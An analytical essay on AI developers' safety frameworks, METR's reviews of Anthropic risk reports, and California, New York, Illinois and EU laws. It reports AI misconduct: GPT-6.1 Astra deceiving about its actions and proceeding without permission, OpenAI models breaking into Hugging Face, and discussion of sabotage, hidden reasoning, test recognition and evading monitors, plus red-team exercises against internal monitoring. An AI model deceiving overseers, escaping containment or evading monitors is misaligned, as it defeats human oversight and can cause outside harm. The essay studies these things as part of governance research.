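Judging each model by its marginal risk can also let the total risk grow with each release. If each new model makes attackers 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the best existing one does, each increase looks minor, but after ten releases attackers are about six times as likely to succeed. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 that OpenAI uses for biological and chemical weapons, prevents this. A company that justifies a release by pointing to its rivals returns to a moving baseline.

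Marginal reasoning is much weaker for some threats. A similar model at another company doesn't remove the risk that a misaligned model will sabotage its own developer's systems. The reasoning is also weak for the most capable model on the market, because attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had ever trained.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

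OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

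The public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders would know that the standard had changed. The condition about overall risk is much weaker than it sounds. In the example with ten companies, one company could let its safeguards' failure rate rise from 50% to 90%, and the attacker's chance of getting help would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. Requiring a company to stay more protective than a rival sets a minimum, but safeguards that fail 90% of the time would meet it if the rival's fail 95% of the time.

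An appendix to Anthropic's policy contains three commitments about competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
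- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their overall efforts. It will delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

OpenAI's clause lets it lower its standards if a rival is careless, while Anthropic's commitments become stricter if its rivals are careful. But the appendix doesn't commit Anthropic to delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, because Anthropic is then not clearly in the lead and its competitors aren't all safe. This is when a commitment would matter most. Anthropic often couldn't rule out this situation, because it lacks inside knowledge of its rivals, and it concedes that in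 many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies.

The gap became more of a practical concern in November 2026, when Anthropic concluded that it had met the research threshold. Two months earlier, after OpenAI cancelled a planned release, Mowshowitz had suggested in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic could hold back its next large models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. A lead of a few months would probably not trigger the appendix, which requires clear evidence that no competitor is about to build a comparable model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

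Anthropic has procedures to keep marginal reasoning from becoming an easy excuse. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If it finds that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must explain in the risk report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation.

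At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a risk report. When marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, must also approve. This check takes the final decision away from the two people closest to the release, but Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the role was major. It is clearer about redactions, since the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. Letting the Trust also declare that marginal risk played a major role would close this loophole.

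### From thresholds to written arguments

Anthropic has also been moving away from fixed tests. In October 2024 it replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. It said that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. In its 2026 policy it also stopped defining lists of controls for future capability levels, which it had found "overly rigid". Its recommendations for the industry now describe what a developer should be able to argue.

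This approach resembles a safety case, a structured argument that Google DeepMind requires at its Critical levels. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as a way for developers to explain their decisions to develop or deploy a system.

OpenAI began to move in the same direction after its models broke into Hugging Face. In August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its current framework. On 29 September it proposed safeguards for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The proposal relies on training models to behave as intended, containing them and monitoring them, according to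 The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

A safety case for a training run might start from the claim that the run won't cause serious harm outside the company. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model attempts something harmful, a 5% chance that containment fails if it does, and a 20% chance that monitoring then misses the attempt. If these figures are right and each takes the earlier events into account, the chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 in 1,000. Reviewers can then challenge each figure, for instance by pointing out that a model able to break out of its containment may also be better than average at evading monitors.

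A capability threshold can't cover much of this, because it concerns what a model is able to do. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI decided not to release in September, was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A model could do both while remaining below every capability threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. The decision is therefore evidence that OpenAI considers more than capabilities, but weaker evidence that it would give up a model its customers wanted.

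Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's proposal would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if fully implemented, but he wasn't sure it would be enough. The proposal covered only reinforcement learning, not how OpenAI's staff and the public use finished models. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also said these requirements slowed its releases.

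But a safety case still needs a limit. If the estimated chance of serious harm is 1 in 1,000, somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. A developer that sets the limit in advance has in effect adopted a risk threshold. A developer that decides after reading its own safety case has more freedom than under a capability threshold, because it controls both the reasoning and the standard the reasoning has to meet. Outsiders may also find it harder to notice that a standard has been gradually loosened across several long safety cases than to notice a changed word in a table.

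Thresholds may return as limits that developers share. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits, each of which developers could exceed only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. OpenAI argued that common standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals, and cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its own pause in September.

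OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely options. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A shared limit would solve the collective action problem only if rivals could trust each other's measurements, which they can't yet do with perplexity.

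### Learning and lost commitment

Some revisions corrected mistakes. Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and adapt, but the company later decided that this level was not dangerous enough to need them. The policy also required comprehensive tests every three months, and Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to test often rather than test well. A developer that could never change such rules would waste effort on the wrong dangers, and might write vaguer rules from the start.

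Companies can also act cautiously without a fixed commitment. OpenAI paused training in September. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and, according to InfoCom, said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. Under its current policy, Anthropic can pause whenever it sees fit.

But being free to pause doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing. The original commitment was valuable because Anthropic made it before knowing what it would have to give up to keep it. Employees, customers and rivals could rely on it in a way they can't rely on a promise to "strongly consider" a pause. This also matters for the collective action problem, since a company is more likely to hold back if it can trust its competitors to do the same. Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but if every company reasons this way, none of them gives the others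 a reason to stop.

Developers can keep some firm commitments even while their thresholds change. In August, OpenAI said its staff would be expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. An auditor with access to the logs could check whether OpenAI followed the 30-minute rule, which would still be useful if the company rewrote every capability threshold.

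Anthropic publishes a revised policy on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. It could instead announce changes a couple of months ahead and assess any model already in testing under both the old and the new wording. When statisticians change how they measure inflation, they similarly publish both the old and new series for a while so that people can compare them. Assessing Mythos 5 under both wordings would have added perhaps a page to its system card and shown readers whether the model was below the threshold only because the threshold had changed.

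## What outside reviewers found and what a company can establish about itself

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, according to its *Updates* page. It has usually agreed with Anthropic's ratings, but not always with the arguments for them. In the clearest case, the February 2026 rating for automated research, METR accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

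### The survey behind a "very low" rating

Anthropic's February report has about 45 pages on sabotage and about five on automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, sets out the argument in those five pages. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and so could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic understands AI research better than any other field and treats it as an early warning for the rest, so it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low.

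The argument depends on the first step. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the tests that could have supported that step, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest available answer, and Anthropic followed up with the other five by direct message. It reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

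This was inaccurate. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and, according to METR's summary of its original review, miscounted the missing response as a negative one. It would have been more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. The error matters even though it affected only one answer out of 16, because this person's first answer had not supported Anthropic's conclusion and the company counted it as support.

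METR left this criticism out of an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence. METR recommends that readers use the original version of the review.

The answer options were a bigger problem than the missing answer. The lowest chance a respondent could pick was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each saw a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior colleague would have ticked the same box as fifteen who saw a 1% chance, yet a 40% chance would hardly justify a rating of "very low". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

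The sample was also small. If a tenth of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 19% of the time.

Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. Suppose two people misread the question and made the model look too capable, while two others misread it and made the model look too weak. Following up with only the first pair corrects their mistakes but not the other pair's, so the final count understates the model's ability even if nobody pressures them. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

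METR also thought the survey's wording might have influenced the answers, though it classed this as a minor issue. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's name at the time for the next level of safeguards, and its opening line told staff that their answers were a main input on ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

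It was more worried about whether people can answer such questions accurately at all. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. This suggests that people can badly misjudge AI's effect on their own work. But the programmers overrated the tools, so the trial doesn't suggest that Anthropic's staff underrated Opus 4.6.

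### Acceleration before full automation

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap, because Anthropic argued only that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it. AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction.

Suppose people spend 20 days of a 100-day project deciding what to do and 80 days doing it. If AI does the second part ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days. Research then moves about 3.6 times as fast, even though the AI can't replace the people who decide what to do.

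Anthropic should have been able to spot this gap, because the policy it adopted in February already defined its threshold for automated AI research as compressing two years of progress into one, a speedup that doesn't require full automation.

METR rated the main steps of the argument separately:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the analysis | Does METR agree with the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
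| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

METR accepted the starting point and the conclusion, but was unsure that one led to the other.

METR also wanted a better reason to treat AI research as an early warning for other fields. It thinks this assumption is likely correct, but Anthropic gave no explicit argument for it. A comparison of models' performance with human experts' in several fields would have helped.

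Soon there was evidence for the objection about acceleration. By October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but concluded that AI couldn't make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduced. Research had sped up before it was fully automated, a possibility the February argument left out.

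### Why it matters that the evidence fell short

METR agreed with the "very low" rating because of evidence that was not in Anthropic's report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible account of it substantially automating a dangerous field.

An example with invented numbers shows how much more this outside evidence could lower a reader's suspicion than the survey does. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 could automate dangerous research. Suppose also that the survey would come out as it did 90% of the time if the model couldn't do this, and 60% of the time if it could, because the lowest answer was so broad. The survey should then lower the reader's estimate only to about 7%. Suppose that several months would pass without a credible report of automation 95% of the time if the model couldn't do it,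 but only 5% of the time if it could. The absence of such a report would then lower the estimate to about 0.4%.

Evidence from months of public use might satisfy a reader who cares only about Opus 4.6, but it comes too late to help a company decide whether to release a model. If Opus 4.6 had been dangerous, the harm that the assessment was supposed to prevent might have happened during those months. And a model that a company keeps to itself, such as Anthropic's Model 2, has no record of public use.

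The same method may also fail on the next model. The survey would have produced much the same answer for a model that staff thought had a serious chance of replacing junior researchers, as long as each of them put that chance below 50%. Being right about Opus 4.6 is therefore little evidence that the method works.

METR had relied on similar outside evidence two months earlier. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR found several of the supporting claims weak, and based its conclusion partly on the weeks in which the public had used the model without a major incident.

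Reviews also take time. METR officially began its review of the automated-research section on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the February argument nor METR's review covered.

### What an outsider's questions can turn up

In the earliest of the five reviews, which covered Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR found an error that the company had missed. Anthropic had argued in the report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. It considered nine routes by which a model might create the conditions for a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or sabotaging decisions inside a major government. It then argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

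Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report for Anthropic, and METR reviewed it externally. METR received an unredacted copy of the report and a draft of the internal review. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company had not trained the model in ways that would make its written chain of thought misleadingly innocent. If a developer penalises a model whenever it writes down a worrying thought, the model may learn to act on such thoughts without writing them down.

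Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that when METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic presumably believed its first answer, and it checked only after someone who didn't share its assumptions questioned it.

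The correction was relevant to METR's main disagreement with the report. METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing any of it down, and that it might also recognise simple tests without reasoning about them. METR considered this unlikely, based on experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and still agreed that the risk was very low.

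The exchange improved the report in other ways. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23.

But METR still had to take a lot on trust. It planned to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to see whether theirs matched, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had grown between models. A developer that wanted to mislead its reviewers could probably have done so easily.

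One way around this is to attack a safeguard instead of reading about it. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found several vulnerabilities. These findings don't depend on a company's description of its own monitoring, though they don't show how often a model would exploit the weaknesses.

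Outside reviewers can also start from their own question instead of a company's risk report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents they use internally. Reviewers who ask several companies the same question can choose which threats, threshold and evidence to consider, whereas those who start from a company's report tend to adopt the company's choices. They may also notice that one company lacks something the other three have.

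METR's reviews leave out about half of what Anthropic rates. METR did not review the two February sections on chemical and biological weapons, and says it lacks expertise in such weapons and in cybersecurity. Anthropic later revised its February rating for known weapons after discovering that its classifiers had been off on the contractor platforms. A review of the text alone would probably not have caught this, since Anthropic didn't know about it. But a reviewer who asked for a list of every place where people could use the models without classifiers might have led the company to look, as the question about training did.

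### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic's internal information grew a great deal in 2026. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models for METR, they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. For its work on automated research, METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR interviewed researchers and saw data on training, as well as test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen.

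METR's best guess was a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, wider than the range for benchmark scores alone. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic had redacted nothing from METR's reviews in May and October, but METR had seen far less evidence for those.

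McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that a public account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. The second reason is a good one if faster AI progress is itself the danger. It also favours the company, and outsiders who can't see the redacted passages can't tell how often commercial sensitivity was the deciding reason.

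Before November, the public had to trust Anthropic's judgement of its own research. It can now trust METR's instead, which is an improvement because METR doesn't sell the models, but most of the argument is still not public.

Experts also interpret the same findings differently. METR's reviewers called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold. After reading their report on the situation in October, Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

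### Grades for frameworks

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. It based the criteria on risk management in safety-critical industries. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The scores ran from 8% to 35%.

These scores are very low, although they depend on how demanding the criteria are. A more useful figure is SaferAI's calculation that a company adopting the best existing practice from all twelve frameworks would still score only 52%. A company with the lowest score could therefore improve greatly by copying its rivals.

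One of the most common gaps was risk tolerance, meaning how much risk a company is willing to accept. SaferAI wanted a number, and the companies generally didn't give one. Without a number, "very low" is hard to interpret.

For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, independent experts grade companies on their policies and conduct in several areas, not only on their frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, the highest overall grade was a C+, and no company did better than a D for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's.

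These grades are weak evidence of how dangerous any particular model is. A small company with no framework would score close to zero even if its model were too weak to pose much extreme risk, and the company with the world's most capable model could earn the top score and still pose more risk than all the others. Policies also change faster than the grades do. Anthropic replaced much of its framework two months after SaferAI published its scores.

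### The case against self-judgement

A company that rates its own models has a stake in the result, because a finding of high risk could delay a release or lead customers to a rival. ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic was preparing for its stock market debut while METR examined its data. These incentives can affect a rating even when staff are honest, because people tend to check a surprising or unwelcome result more carefully than a convenient one. The follow-up messages after the survey showed this pattern.

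The company can also choose its criteria after it has some idea of the results. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic changed the thresholds for two of the four threats it rates. An outsider setting the thresholds would at least not have been waiting to release a model.

The company didn't publish the survey's answer options or the fact that one person never answered. METR learned of both from private correspondence. A careful reader of the public risk report could have objected to the small sample, but could not have found these two flaws, the most embarrassing ones.

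The most serious worry is that the company would have published the same rating whatever it found. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a company would rate 99% of safe models "low" but would also find a way to rate 90% of dangerous ones "low". A model rated "low" would still have about a 9% chance of being dangerous, barely less than the 10% chance before the rating. If the company would rate only 10% of dangerous models "low", that chance would fall to about 1%.

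Nobody outside Anthropic knows which kind of company it is. Mowshowitz complains that at several points in the August report, Anthropic essentially concedes his objections without changing its conclusions. METR had suggested a partial remedy in 2025 by asking Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. If a company names that evidence before it runs the tests, readers can see that the rating could have come out differently.

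Anthropic raised several ratings in August and announced in November that it had met its research threshold, which is some evidence that it was not determined to give itself good news. But no rating in the February or August report was higher than "low".

### The case for it

Developers know their models best, and outsiders can be wrong because they know less. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, since people inside the labs had been warning about it for some time. The insiders seem to have been closer to the truth on this question, and they gave their warnings despite a commercial interest in seeming safe.

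It would also be hard to hand the assessment to an outside organisation. METR can't assess biological weapons, and few organisations could match a large developer's staff and computing power. Giving outsiders more access creates more ways for secrets to leak. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents, one in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and another in which they probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that held the details of several companies' training methods would be a very attractive target.

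Outside reviewers also have no settled standard to apply. An accountant can check a company's books against accounting rules known in advance, but no such rules specify how many experts a developer must survey, or how low their estimates must be, before the developer may call a risk very low. Without such rules, reviewers mostly replace the company's judgement with their own. This removes the conflict of interest, which is valuable, but doesn't make the judgement more scientific.

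Defenders of self-judgement can also rightly point out that published criteria invite criticism. METR could show that the February argument had a gap because Anthropic had written the argument down. Critics would have had much less to examine if the company had released its models without explanation. This is the best argument for frameworks and risk reports as they stand, but it supports publishing the evidence more than letting the company make the final judgement about what the evidence means.

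### Evidence before audits

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that much of the discussion about auditing AI companies is premature. She writes in a personal capacity about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. She says that companies' claims about this risk are far too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions. An auditor who confirmed that a risk was "low" would be confirming a claim with no precise meaning.

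Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence first, and to publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could judge whether its conclusions were right. They could also tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, which is difficult when they see only a verdict. This matters because companies currently invite their own reviewers. She adds that scientists outside the industry stand to lose as much as anyone from a catastrophe but would gain much less than company employees from moving fast, so they might accept different trade-offs.

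Cotra concedes that perfect transparency is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which she offers as an example, included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. Six weeks after her essay, METR's assessment of Anthropic fell much further short of her standard because the company had redacted most of the best evidence.

Her standard is easier to meet in some cases than in others. Details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help a rival do the same, so publishing them could harm safety as well as profits, but the wording of a staff survey could hardly help anyone build a better model. Anthropic could have printed the question, the possible answers, how many people chose each one before and after the follow-ups, and the fact that one person never answered. With that information, which would have filled about half a page, any reader could have made most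 of METR's criticisms of the survey.

Anthropic largely accepts the principle. It states in its policy that it would prefer third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate, and McCandlish says that reviewers form a clearer picture the more access they have. But according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February version of the policy commits the company only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of its risk reports. He concludes that the policy ultimately depends on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report, and thought that it should at least request one for the next.

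## What laws and auditors add to a company's own criteria

Large developers now have legal duties as well as voluntary policies, but under each of the four main laws, a developer still writes its own capability thresholds. The American state laws mostly require it to follow what it wrote and describe its risks honestly. The European Commission can also reject a developer's judgement that the risk is acceptable.

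| Law | Who sets the thresholds | Who judges whether a model meets them | What can happen if the judgement is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The developer | The developer | No penalty under this law if the developer followed its framework and spoke reasonably and in good faith; otherwise up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The developer | The developer, though a state office and a research centre will review frameworks | As in California, but up to $3 million for repeat violations |
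| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audits from 1 January 2028) | The developer | The developer, with a yearly outside audit of compliance | As in New York |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | The developer | The developer at first, but the Commission can evaluate the model itself | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw the model |

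### A legal duty to follow one's own rules

Under the California law, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer is large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. The law doesn't specify where a threshold should be or how much risk may remain. A developer could probably meet the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

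The duty to comply is still an important change, because a developer that broke its own policy used to risk little more than bad publicity, and now the state's attorney general can sue it. In February, OpenAI and outside experts disagreed about whether OpenAI's policy required safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex. A court could settle such a dispute if the disputed promise is in the framework the developer published under the law.

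But the law penalizes developers for breaking their commitments, not for making weak ones, which gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to run its classifiers on every platform, another promises to run them "where appropriate", and both leave them off on the same kind of platform for a year. The danger is the same, but the first developer has clearly broken its framework and the second probably hasn't.

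A developer can also change the commitments in its framework. Under the California law, it must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. The law does not prevent a developer from raising a threshold that a new model is about to cross, as long as it explains why.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic's February rating for known weapons was probably made in good faith, because the company didn't know its classifiers were off on the contractor platforms. It is harder to say whether it was reasonable not to have checked. The exception covers only statements, so a developer couldn't use it as a defence for failing to follow its framework.

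Anthropic wouldn't automatically violate the California law by breaking a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy and not in its separate legal framework. But the law's ban on misleading statements also covers statements outside that framework, so it could apply to a risk report.

The law is stricter on one point than some companies' own reasoning. A developer may disregard the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't disregard the risk just because a rival's chatbot would give the same answer.

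California's penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about ten minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times as much. A California lawsuit could still hurt the company by creating bad publicity and exposing internal documents.

### What developers must report

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours. All three states define such incidents narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and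 didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

OpenAI's models caused no known injuries when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would probably count under SB 53 only if the models deceived OpenAI. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that escapes a test environment has deceived anyone or has just found a flaw in it. A law meant to give governments early warning should clearly cover this kind of incident. California's suit over the break-in relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, so it may do little to clarify how courts will interpret SB 53.

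Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This could matter for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the public can't use. But the summaries are exempt from public records laws, so outsiders will have to trust that officials read them critically.

Employees are another source of information. California protects staff who tell the attorney general about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protections cover those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher in another role who noticed that a staff survey had miscounted an answer might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

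### New York's reviewers and Illinois's auditors

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to implement the law. The office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

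New York has begun preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to lead enforcement, as Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports. Guidance described in the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* already sets quarterly deadlines for the summaries on internal use.

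The most promising addition is a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state office review companies' frameworks. Its staff could warn the state that a threshold is too high before anyone is harmed.

It is less clear what the state could do with this advice. The attorney general can seek penalties for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and a developer's failure to follow its own framework, but not for a badly chosen threshold. The state might argue that a vague framework doesn't describe the thresholds "in detail", but a developer could describe a bad threshold in detail. New rules from the office might help, if it has the power to make them.

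Illinois requires outside audits, which neither California nor New York does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it doesn't require developers to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 2028. Their other duties start in 2027, including registering with the state, publishing a transparency report with each new model and reporting critical safety incidents.

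The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's attorney general can request the report, but the developer may redact that copy too.

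### Where a regulator can disagree

Unlike the state laws, the EU's AI Act directly requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A provider could follow its own framework perfectly and still break the law if the framework didn't reduce the risk enough.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but providers that don't sign have to show compliance another way. Signatories define their own tiers of risk and decide in advance what would make a risk acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer, shows how much freedom this leaves. A model reaches its example tier for cyberattacks if it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe this definition. If another developer chose 40 hours instead,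 a model that could only manage 20-hour challenges would reach only the first developer's tier.

Under its Frontier Governance Framework for the Code, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", which it doesn't quantify. It "may" ask outside experts for input, and it assesses the framework's adequacy at least once a year. It also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. This record could be very useful to a regulator because it shows where to look for a mistake.

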